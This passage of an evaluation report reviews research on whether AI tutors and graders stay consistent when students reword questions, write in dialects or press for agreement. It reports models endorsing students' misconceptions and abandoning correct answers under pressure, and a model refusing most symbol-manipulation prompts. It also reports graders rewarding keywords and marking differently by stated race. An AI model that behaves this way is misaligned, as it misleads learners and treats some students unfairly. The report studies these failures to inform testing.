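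The Qwen 3 models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a long chain of steps before answering. In the largest model, reasoning lowered the mismatch rate from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA, from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 4.1% to 3.1% on GSM8K. It raised the rate from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. A model can catch a misreading while working through a maths problem, but reasoning can't supply an obscure fact that the model never learned.

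Using a larger model doesn't eliminate the problem. Yu and colleagues trained their paraphrase generator against a single small model, and its paraphrases still caused errors in larger models, though each paraphrase did so less often.

### Multiple-choice questions and reworded maths problems

Models also change their answers to rephrased multiple-choice questions, even though the format leaves less room to vary. Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models almost 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. Each question appeared in its original wording and in five rephrasings, with the same four answer options. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and three or four different answers to 2% to 6%. Reading-comprehension questions had the highest rate.

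On MMLU, a benchmark of 57 academic subjects, 28 of the 34 models were also less accurate on rephrased questions, five did about the same and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a school can use ordinary benchmark scores to compare them. But those scores will tend to overstate how accurate a model is when questions are worded differently.

The 15% to 30% figure averages very different models. Six of the 34 scored about 24%, roughly what guessing among four options would give, and their scores were almost identical on every benchmark. They may have picked the same option each time, which would make them look perfectly consistent. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. GPT-4o mini wrote all the rephrasings, and Lunardi and colleagues leave manual checking to future work, so some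 answers may have changed because the rephrasing changed the question's meaning.

In a side experiment, each model's answer was decided by majority vote over five chains of reasoning. This usually improved accuracy by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%. That contrasts with the gains for Qwen 3, perhaps because these older models were not trained in long reasoning.

Faghih and colleagues cite Han and colleagues' *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing on LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) as evidence that rewording maths problems can change results substantially. In an example from *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024), a woman with four roommates splits a monthly bill of $100 equally with them, and the problem is to find what each roommate pays in a year. The model was right in only 15% of attempts and most often answered $300, which splits the bill among four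 people instead of five. When the problem said that she lives with "4 other people", the model was right in 95% of attempts. The new wording makes it clearer that five people share the bill, so the model may have improved because the problem was better written.

*RePro* (2026) uses proofs to check that rewritten maths problems are valid and have the right reference answer. Scores fell most for small models, including a drop of 21.1 points on the easiest level for one with 1.5 billion parameters. Some other models improved, often because the rewriting clarified a condition or standardised the notation. A student's rewording is unlikely to do that, so these gains are weak evidence of how well a tutor will handle questions that students rephrase.

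Most of the models in these studies have since been replaced. Faghih and colleagues published in July 2026, but the newest of their 13 models date from spring 2025, and Lunardi and colleagues' models are older. The exact rates shouldn't be applied to a tutor a school might buy now.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models handle simple rewording well, but they still make errors when a question's logical form changes. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and three older models in April 2026. Gu and Chen wrote 350 logic questions with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined", and rewrote each in four ways. One rewrite reversed the question, which usually changed the right answer.

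A change to the passive voice, such as "Is the ground made wet?" for "Is the ground wet?", caused little trouble. The models got both versions right in 94% to 99.7% of cases. Some models had more trouble when "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" was replaced by the equivalent "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". GPT-5.4 got both versions right in 94% of cases, but GPT-5.4-mini in only 72%. Both models answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 86.6% of the questions and GPT-5.4-mini for 60.3%. This matters to a school because a vendor may use the smaller model to save money, and the two would look identical in a test with one wording per question.

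GPT-5.4 did worst on questions with stacked negatives, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" It got every version right for only half of these questions. Students rarely write like this, but a confused one might ask, "so it's not true that heavier things don't fall faster?"

Raising the reasoning setting to high increased the share of questions for which GPT-5.4-mini got all versions right from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% overall, but its results changed sharply on some types of question. It rose from 50% to 94% on stacked negatives and fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", because it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some" and was wrong each time. A vendor who raises the reasoning setting should therefore repeat the whole test.

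*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast in problems about which objects stand in front of others. Shuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting them, such as changing "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for the newer GPT-5. Adding irrelevant statements made GPT-5-mini change 14.8% of its answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its average accuracy barely changed.

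Rewording competition maths problems lowers the accuracy of large models only slightly. *Magenta* (2026) paraphrased every problem in the 2026 AIME, a US contest for school students. The accuracy of the large K2-Horizon model fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of a much smaller version from 80.0% to 70.0%. The set has 30 problems, so these drops amount to one problem and three problems. In a related test that changed names or numbers rather than rephrasing the problems, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports a drop of 1.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 school-level problems.

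*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) is a much harsher test that puts AIME problems through 13 structural changes, including one that lays the text out vertically. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by about half for two open-weight models. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, and it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Students don't write questions this way, so the test is more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting how often a tutor will fail.

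The most reassuring result comes from open-ended questions. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested both models on 15 questions about bird flu from online discussions, running each of five reformulations 30 times. Both models' answers stayed very similar in meaning. For 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5's answers agreed more across reformulations than across repeats of the same prompt. But the reformulations varied the style of reasoning, such as step-by-step or intuitive, and two answers can score high on overall similarity even if one fact differs.

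### Spelling, dialect and language

How a question is worded also depends on the student. Some students type carelessly, some speak a different variety of English at home, and some are still learning English. If a tutor handles one group's wording less well, those students consistently get worse answers.

Misspellings are common in informal writing. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites research in which about a quarter of the words in real text messages departed from standard spelling, and another study in which a typo rate of 10% lowered models' performance. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated slips on real keyboard layouts in several languages. Performance fell consistently, most of all on tasks that require reasoning or a written answer, as tutoring does. Romanou and colleagues found that typos and similar errors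 could lower the score of even a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, by several points. The effect of casual language without spelling errors is less clear. Faghih and colleagues included casual rewordings, but their conflict rates combine these with all the other rewordings.

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, tested three models on six varieties of English. They used software to apply each dialect's grammatical rules to the questions. In African American English, for example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". They left the answer options in standard English. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, lost on yes/no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and MMLU.

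| Variety of English | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | −1.9 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Appalachian | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| Chicano | −0.5 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| Indian | −2.3 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| Singaporean | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 |
| Southern | −1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 |

The large loss for Chicano English on MMLU is probably misleading. The software altered only 6,772 of the questions, but the model's score on those is compared with its score on 11,672, so the altered questions may have been harder. When Pan and colleagues looked only at questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, Chicano English caused the fewest errors of all six varieties.

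By that second measure, GPT-4o-mini got 7.7% of the MMLU questions wrong in African American English and 11.2% in Singaporean English. Pan and colleagues emphasise these larger figures because they concern questions the model can answer. However, the measure counts only the answers that got worse, so almost any rewording would produce a loss. The main results also include no rewordings within standard English for comparison. Some of the 7.7% is therefore probably ordinary sensitivity to wording rather than a penalty for dialect.

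The true penalty could still be larger than in the table. Pan and colleagues cite research in which models lost more accuracy on African American English written by people than on text converted by software. They also traced much of the loss to a few features: "it" in place of "there", a missing "is" or "are", and "y'all". In the three American dialects where they examined these features, a single feature accounted for 64% to 85% of the loss on the questions it affected. Dropping "the" rarely reduced accuracy. A school can use these findings to choose which features to include in its own wording sets.

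The fault in all of these tests was a wrong answer, but a tutor can also give a correct answer that suits some students less well. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models favoured standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. A correct explanation in standard English differs only in style, but it may still feel like a correction to a student who only wanted help with physics.

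*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that models gave less accurate answers to users with less formal education or weaker English, with the largest losses for non-native speakers with little education. A version of Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The researchers told the models about each user's background, so the results concern the effect of that information, not just the wording of the question. The models tested are old, but a tutor that stores student profiles could have the same problem.

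When a student asks a question in another language, the tutor can retrieve different course material before the model writes anything. In *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students*, Shen, Ai and colleagues (2026) built a GPT-4 tutor for a data science course and tested it with 382 posts from the course's online forum. They translated the posts into Mandarin, and a native speaker corrected the translations. For each version of a post, the tutor retrieved the ten most similar passages from the course materials. For questions about concepts, the Mandarin and English versions shared an average of only 5.7 of the ten passages. When the tutor first translated the Mandarin back into English, the overlap rose to 7.0 for these questions and from 6.8 to 8.2 for programming questions.

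A different passage may be just as useful, so these figures don't show that students who wrote in Mandarin would have received worse answers. Shen and colleagues graded answers only for the translated questions. All the answers about concepts were correct, and 93% were helpful. For questions about course rules and deadlines, 81% of answers were correct and 62% were helpful. The most common fault in the Mandarin part of the replies was that some or all of it was missing. A student who reads English poorly would get little from such a reply, even if the English part was right.

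*Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) found that feedback centred on English could improve results, depending on the language and the model, so replying in the student's own language isn't always best. But the students in that experiment were also simulated by language models, which may understand English feedback much better than a child does.

### How student questions differ from benchmark rephrasings

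These experiments may be a poor guide to real tutoring, because students don't write like benchmark paraphrases. Liu and colleagues found grammatical errors in 15.5% of 600 questions to their course assistant, and in about 20% of those from the introductory course. Some students pasted in code without asking anything. About 35% of the forum posts that Shen and colleagues collected concerned a particular project, quiz or exam question, and many gave only its number, such as "P2 Q10", which leaves nothing to rephrase. Shen and colleagues had to add a separate step to look up the numbered question, because ordinary search often failed to find it.

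Students also leave out information that a benchmark paraphrase would keep. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026), which examined students' prompts for programming tasks, one student asked for a program that "outputs amount of negative numbers in the array" without saying what the function should return. Two students who describe a task in different detail are asking different questions, so different replies aren't necessarily a fault in the tutor. Other cases are closer to true rephrasing. Students using the audit chatbot in *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* said it failed to understand them when they wrote "program" instead of "protocol". A person playing the same role would probably have worked out what they meant.

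Benchmark conflict rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often students will get conflicting answers. The benchmarks leave out the typos, missing details and pasted code that make real questions harder, which suggests the rates are too low. But most of the rates come from older models, and some benchmarks contain faulty rephrasings, so the rates could be too high for a current tutor.

Accuracy in real courses doesn't show how often a model would change its answer if a question were rephrased. Liu and colleagues judged 92.3% of their assistant's replies correct and helpful, 5.5% unhelpful or off the point, and 2.2% wrong. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), a study of a large university maths class, 75.3% of the AI's answers were fully correct and another 12% mostly correct. Both evaluations used only the students' own wordings.

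Tutoring also requires longer replies than most benchmarks, which usually score a final answer. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) gave five older OpenAI models 110 college algebra problems each, and the models solved 85.5% of them on average. When evaluators posed as students and asked for guidance, only 56.6% of the conversations were free of errors, although 90% showed good teaching. The drop isn't surprising, because a conversation contains many replies. If a tutor gets each reply right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 60% of ten-reply conversations will be free of errors. A student's wording can also affect each of those replies.

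## Questions that contain a wrong belief or press for agreement

Students often include a suggested answer in their question. On a multiple-choice problem whose answer is C, they may write "Is it B?", "I think it's B" or "My teacher says it's B". Unlike the neutral "What's the answer?", these wordings add a guess, a belief or a claim about what someone else said. A good reply still gives C as the answer, but it also explains why B is wrong and, in the last case, might suggest checking what the teacher said.

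A teacher's word is some evidence, so a tutor that can't work out the answer might reasonably lean towards B. The tutor is at fault if it answers C to the plain question but B when the student mentions B. A tester can check for this by adding wordings that mention B to the wording set and recording which answer the tutor supports.

### How training can reward agreement

After an LLM has learned from text, companies usually train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, and the company then trains the LLM to produce replies with higher scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people tend to choose replies that agree with the user, the scores will favour agreement.

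Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training, in which

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

and β controls how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model endorses a student's wrong belief in 30% of its replies and corrects it in 70%, and endorsements score one point higher. With β = 1, the share of endorsements rises to 54%. If the model had endorsed the belief in only 1% of replies, the share would rise to just 2.7%. The same bias in the scores therefore does much more damage on questions where the model was already unsure.

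Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement when a user's question expresses a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Raters may choose agreeing replies because the replies sound supportive, or because the raters share the misconception.

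People seem to have only a weak preference for agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. In the set with the largest gap, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the set with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, but a model could still learn from this that agreement is generally rewarded.

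Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A school can control whether its tutor adds a student profile to the prompt, and a test should include the profile if it does.

### What happens when a student names an answer

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, gave five OpenAI models the 14,042 questions in MMLU, each in five versions. One version was the plain question. Two asked "Is it ...?", one about the right answer and the other about a wrong one. In the last two, the student was "thinking it's either" one option or another. One of these versions included the right answer, and the other gave two wrong answers.

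The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered 68% of the plain questions correctly. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 points, to about 83%, when the student named the right answer and fell by up to 15 points, to 53%, when the student named only wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the gap between these two cases was about 8 points. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had named in 6.2% of cases, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-4o.

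Arvin shows this effect in a single question. In the plain version, GPT-4.1-nano gave the right option, B, a probability of 63.7%. When the student named C, the probability of C rose from 20.7% to 98.9%. When the student named A and D, the probability of D rose from 14.2% to 99.9%. The model would thus answer B, C or D depending on the student's guess.

The models had to reply with a single letter, so a tutor that works through the problem first may do better. Naming an option also repeats its text in the prompt, which could make the model more likely to choose it even if it has no tendency to agree.

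Some ways of stating a belief have more influence than others. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 21 of them on 14 open-weight models with about 42,000 factual questions. Averaged across topics, a wrong opinion made the models abandon 19.5% of their right answers, and a right opinion made them correct 52.8% of their wrong ones. Saying that an expert had given the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 16 points. Only "we think the answer is ..." had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from about 57% to 28%. That version also asked "What do we think the answer is?", which some models may have read as a request to repeat the opinion. Users' claims of their own expertise made almost no difference. "My teacher says it's B" is therefore probably riskier than "I think it's B", with or without a claim to know the subject well.

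Models are less sycophantic when users ask a question than when they state a view, at least on debatable topics. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask don't tell*, turned 40 yes/no questions into statements and gave both forms to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models showed almost no sycophancy in response to the questions but much more in response to the statements, especially those that began with "I believe" or "I am convinced".

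The newest models respond differently to some of these cues. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with "Is Luna the better choice?", and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. But in 103 of the 106 models, ending with "maybe?" drew more agreement than ending with "right?". Telling the model "I've settled on Luna" before asking the plain question raised agreement by 24 points on average. These choices have no right answer, so the results don't measure errors, but they suggest that a school testing a tutor only with "It's B, right?" could wrongly conclude that the tutor resists pressure in general.

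### Tutors under three kinds of pressure

Kasneci and Kasneci tested what happens when a student resists a correction. Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, contains 360 misconceptions, 60 each from maths, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. One language model wrote them and another checked them. The main results use 252 of the 360.

In each four-message conversation, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses for agreement, and the tutor replies again. Only the last reply counts. The student opens with one of three levels of confidence ("Maybe I'm wrong, but I think", "I think" or "I'm pretty sure") and later applies one of three kinds of pressure. This gives nine versions of each misconception, or 2,268 conversations per model.

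The table shows how often the last reply endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction.

| Pressure | What the student does | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Says that their notes support the misconception | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Emotion | Asks the tutor not to say they are wrong again | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced context | Mentions a specialist field in which the claim might hold | 7.7% | 17.9% |

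Overall, 14.1% of 4,529 replies failed (14.2% for GPT-5.2 and 14.0% for Claude). A buyer who saw only these rates would miss that GPT-5.2 was weaker with upset students and Claude was weaker with students who used advanced terms.

In one advanced-context example, a student thinks that the only solution to x² = 9 is 3. After the tutor's correction, the student brings up complex analysis, where mathematicians may choose a single value for a square root. GPT-5.2 accepted 3 as the correct solution "in those specific frames". Claude replied that in ordinary algebra the equation has two solutions, 3 and −3. The student's remark about complex analysis is partly true, but −3 is still a solution.

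The student's confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude did worst with hesitant students who mentioned an advanced context, failing in 27.0% of those conversations, compared with 12.3% and 14.3% at the two higher levels of confidence. In chemistry, it failed in 22 of 42 conversations with these hesitant students. Overall failure rates by subject ranged from 10.4% of replies in biology to 17.5% in chemistry.

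These rates don't show how much of the failure the pressure caused, because the benchmark has no version in which the student simply asks for another explanation. Some of the failed replies might have been wrong anyway. The student's messages also come from fixed templates. Kasneci and Kasneci present the results as a warning sign to check before release, not as an estimate for tutors in general.

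### How reliable the 14% figure is

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as the judges, and they disagreed on 530 replies (11.7%). Claude flagged 14.1% of GPT-5.2's replies and 13.9% of its own. GPT-5.2 flagged 5.3% of Claude's replies and none of its own, so a vendor that used only GPT-5.2 to test a tutor built on GPT-5.2 would have reported a failure rate of zero. GPT-5.2 may have favoured its own replies, but it also flagged far fewer of Claude's replies than Claude did.

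A tactful correction and a polite concession can use much the same language, which is part of the difficulty. In one conversation, a student believes that a minimum wage never causes unemployment and says that their notes agree. GPT-5.2 replied that this was therefore the correct answer for the purposes of the course. Acting as judges, GPT-5.2 passed the reply as pragmatic, and Claude failed it for deferring to notes that could be wrong.

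Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 disputed replies themselves and classed 520 as failures. They also checked a random sample of replies on which the judges had agreed. They overturned the verdict on 10 of 98 usable replies that both judges had passed.

The 14.1% figure is therefore probably too low by their standard. The judges agreed on a pass for roughly 3,900 replies. If about 10% of those are also failures, the true rate is close to 23%, though the sample is small and anything from about 19% to 29% is plausible. But the people who checked the replies had also designed the benchmark and defined the fault. Independent teachers might be more forgiving, particularly about the minimum wage, where economists disagree about the evidence.

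### Repeated challenges

A student may also keep questioning an answer without giving a reason. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) followed a model's first answer with five messages, each combining a challenge such as "You are wrong" with a new wording of the same question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on maths problems fell from 80.4% to a low of 50.0%. With "Are you sure?" it fell from 81.2% to 71.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU fell less under "You are wrong", from 89.5% to 84.1%.

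The challenge probably matters more than the rewording. When He and colleagues repeated the same questions to Gemini 1.5 Flash without a challenge, its accuracy varied by at most 2.8 points. Challenges harmed that model more without rewording than with it. However, the researchers didn't test rewording without a challenge in the same kind of conversation.

They also give a way to predict where accuracy will end up. If each challenge makes a model abandon a share p of its right answers and correct a share q of its wrong ones, accuracy moves towards q / (p + q). A tutor that abandons 5% and corrects 15% will approach 75%, so repeated challenges lower its accuracy if it started at 90% and raise it if it started at 50%. Asking "Are you sure?" can therefore help on hard questions, where accuracy starts low, but do harm on easy ones.

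All the models in that experiment are old, and results for newer ones conflict. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asked "Are you sure?" after each of 200 questions. GPT-5.2's right answers fell from 133 to 67, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 169 to 174 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 131 to 132. Claude corrected 10 answers but made 9 new errors. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) challenged models over eight rounds and found nearly the opposite ranking, with 347 flips for Claude 4.5 and 76 for GPT-5.2.

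The two tests used different questions and challenges, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a tutor. Ordinary accuracy isn't a safe basis either. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven leading models arguments against their answers and found that they differed widely in how often they abandoned correct ones, even when their accuracy was similar. The rates also varied strongly by subject, so a school should test tutors this way on its own course questions.

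### When deferring or softening is right

There are two objections to treating such replies as failures. First, a tutor should sometimes defer to the teacher. If a student's notes say that 0 is not a natural number, the student could lose marks if the tutor insists on the other convention. Second, blunt correction can discourage students, and a student who gives up won't learn from an accurate reply. Kasneci and Kasneci cite research in which feedback sometimes lowered performance.

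They agree that tact and deference to course conventions can be appropriate, so a warm or cautious reply can pass. They count a reply as a failure only if, after the student has pressed for agreement, it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that the tutor should correct at that level of teaching.

This largely answers the point about discouragement, since a tutor can soften its tone without changing its verdict. It answers the point about deference less fully, because the tutor often can't see the notes and the student may have copied them wrongly. The tutor can check whether a different convention would make the student's statement true. A different definition of "natural number" might, but no convention makes 6 ÷ ½ equal 3. If the tutor can't tell, it can ask for the exact sentence in the notes. Kasneci and Kasneci didn't study learners, so their work doesn't show which replies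 help students most.

Suppose a student writes that 6 ÷ ½ is 3 because dividing makes numbers smaller. The tutor explains that 6 ÷ ½ means the number of halves in 6. The student answers, "But my notes say dividing makes numbers smaller. Please don't tell me I'm wrong again."

A tutor that gives in might reply, "I'm sorry, I didn't mean to upset you! Dividing does generally make numbers smaller, so your answer makes sense." The tutor never says that 6 ÷ ½ is 3, but the student will probably keep believing it.

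A kind and correct reply could be, "This trips up a lot of people, and the rule in your notes does work when you divide by a number bigger than 1. But ½ is less than 1, so the rule doesn't apply and 3 isn't the answer here. Imagine 6 pizzas, each cut in half. How many halves do you have?" The tutor reassures the student and explains where the rule holds, but says clearly that the answer is wrong. It also offers an easy next step without giving the solution.

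When a student wrongly insists that 6 ÷ ½ is 3, a tester can check that the tutor gives the same verdict and the same amount of help as it gives a student who simply asks whether 6 ÷ ½ is 3. The test also needs to include students who press just as hard for a right answer, because otherwise a tutor could pass by contradicting everyone.

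## Marks for the same content and for the same work graded again

A student's mark can vary with the wording of the answer, and by chance from one grading run to the next, even when the student's knowledge is the same.

### The same content in different words

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight model, grade students' answers to science questions. They then altered the answers with software and had the model grade them again. Paraphrasing made almost no difference to the model's accuracy. Typos and inserted filler words lowered it, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most.

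Swapping a few words probably does more harm than rewriting the whole answer because some of the synonyms were wrong. A program that swaps words without regard to context could turn "metal conducts heat" into "metal directs heat", and a careful teacher might also mark that down. Deng and colleagues looked at two correct answers that the grader had rejected after such a swap and found that a substitution could change the meaning or break the grammar. Part of the drop is therefore due to a fault in the test rather than in the grader.

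The paraphrase result is more encouraging, but individual marks can change even when the average stays steady. The grader also wasn't very accurate to begin with. It matched the reference label for 76% of answers when choosing between "correct" and "incorrect", and for 57% when choosing among five categories. Finer categories also create more borderline cases, where rewording could move an answer from one category to another.

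In maths, the same answer can take different forms. When Gupta and colleagues tested five models on algebra problems, they had GPT-4 compare each answer with the correct one and reply only "True" or "False". Human reviewers found 25 mistakes in its verdicts. For example, GPT-4 had treated 2/4 and 0.5 as different and had rejected answers that used another symbol for multiplication. The paper gives the error rate as 6.3%, but 25 mistakes in 550 answers (110 from each model) would be 4.5%. The models made similar mistakes when tutoring. In 150 conversations, the reviewers found four cases of a tutor rejecting a correct answer and three of a tutor rejecting a correct step. Some of these mistakes came from treating √3 + √4 and √4 + √3 as different.

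The form of an answer matters if the question asks for a particular form. If a question asks for a simplified fraction, a student who writes 2/4 may have the right value but hasn't finished. A grader needs to know whether the question requires that form or only the value.

Newer models can still have trouble with equivalent forms. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) used two models to grade a Belgian mathematics entrance exam. Marks from GLM 5.3 Flash, a small open-weight model, correlated with human marks at 0.93 in geometry but only 0.77 in trigonometry, where problems can often be solved in several valid ways. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.92. GLM also tended to give credit for steps that looked like the right formula but contained an error.

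Giving marks to work because it looks familiar is the opposite error to rejecting work in an unfamiliar form, and it happens with words too. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes gave exam answers marks for keywords even when the answers showed no real understanding.

### When wording should count

In a science answer, wording should affect the mark only if it changes the content, but a single word can do that, as in "metal conducts heat" and "metal blocks heat". *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which reviews research on automated marking of short answers, notes that small differences in wording or even punctuation can justify different marks in school tests. A grader therefore has to recognise which small differences change the meaning. This may be harder with younger children, whose writing is less like the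 text that models learned from.

If a writing test marks grammar and ideas separately, a rewording that adds grammatical errors should lower the grammar mark and leave the ideas mark unchanged.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested whether a grader can ignore writing quality when it isn't relevant. They work for the company behind the test they studied. The test asks students how they would handle situations such as a conflict in a group project. GPT-5 models look for relevant features in each answer, and a conventional statistical model turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers from 318 students and scored them again.

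Random spelling errors made little difference until they affected about 35% of the characters. At 30%, "robust to spelling errors" became "rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs", but the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. The researchers also used a model to rewrite the answers at different reading levels, from about third grade to thirteenth grade on a standard readability scale. The simplest versions scored 2.89 on average and the most complex 3.22. That gap is small on this scale, but more complex writing consistently scored higher. The simplest versions were about 12 words shorter than the originals, so they may have lost some content.

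The scorer did respond to content. When Walsh and Ivan paired each answer with a question about a different skill, the average score fell to 1.69.

All of these results are averages, so a school would also want to know how often an individual score moved by half a point or more.

### Students writing in a second language or a dialect

Walsh and Ivan's result is only weak evidence that graders treat second-language writers fairly. About 80% of the students had native or near-native English, and random typos are unlike learners' errors. A learner may leave out "the", choose a nearly right word or use another language's sentence structure.

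Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared marks from five older open-weight models with human marks on 6,482 essays by English learners. Each essay had separate marks from 1 to 5 for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. The marks from Llama 3.1 70B agreed best with the human marks but were 0.66 lower on average. Across the datasets with separate marks, models often marked language features such as grammar and conventions especially harshly.

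Grammar is a legitimate part of a writing mark, but the human markers had already taken the errors into account, and the models penalised them further. This doesn't show that the models treat learners worse than native speakers who make the same errors. The human markers may have judged the essays by what they expected of learners, while the models applied a general standard. A direct test would need both groups' essays marked with the same rubric.

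Other evidence on language background is indirect. *Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026) cites research by Guo and colleagues, who found that training a scorer on few essays could distort English learners' marks and that a large training set could reduce the bias. AlGhamdi describes a study by Grévisse of 2,288 answers from medical students in Luxembourg, nearly all in French or English. The language of the answer accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variation in marks. But the study compared different answers, so it can't show whether an answer would have received the same mark in another language.

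Evidence on dialect is scarcer still. Pan and colleagues tested how well models answer questions in African American, Singaporean and other varieties of English, not how they mark. In an example from *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, ChatGPT gave identical work 1 out of 2 when the student was described as "White" and then 0 out of 2 when the student was described as "Black". The wording was the same, so this example concerns stated race rather than dialect. Without repeated runs, the difference in this single example could also be due to chance. A school can avoid this risk by removing names and background details before grading, but the student's dialect would remain in the answer.

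An automated grader can agree well with human markers across a whole class even if it is slightly too generous to most students and much too harsh to a few second-language writers. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of research on second-language learners, warns that agreement statistics can't resolve concerns about what the marks measure and whether they are comparable. To find out whether language background affects marks, a teacher can pair answers that make the same points, one in standard English and one in a learner's English or a dialect, and a tester can count how often the grader gives the two different marks.

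### Changes to the rubric's wording

The exam body's wording can also affect the marks. Kucia and colleagues gave each model two versions of the instructions. One listed only the qualities to mark and the scale, while the other added full descriptions of each level. The models used both versions to grade the same set of nearly 25,000 essays by US school students, with a single overall mark from 1 to 6 for each essay. The longer version raised Llama 3.1 70B's average by about a third of a mark and GPT-OSS-120B's by about 0.8.

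The longer instructions brought all five models closer to the human markers on these essays. On the English learners' essays, with six marks each, the same instructions lowered Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with the human markers from 0.32 to 0.24 on QWK, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Two of the other models improved slightly. Adding detail to a rubric therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate marks, and it can raise or lower a whole class's results.

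A few words about how strict to be can distort marks much more. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used language models to grade the code that 570 students had written for a computer vision exam worth 35 marks. They normally instructed the model to be a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. In a harsher version, they instructed it to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit if the code didn't run correctly. With the harsher instructions, the average error rose to 8 marks or more for 14 of 17 open-weight models, and three models gave almost every student zero.

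The harsher version states a different policy, so a human marker who followed it would also give lower marks. But it conflicted with the rubric, which awarded partial credit, and some models handled the conflict badly. In two of the test runs, the researchers read the explanations given with zero marks and found that 20% in one run and 43% in the other listed points the student had earned.

The two harsh rules caused most of the added error. Keeping them and changing only the adjective, for instance from "strict" to "fair", moved the average error by about one to two marks, in no consistent direction.

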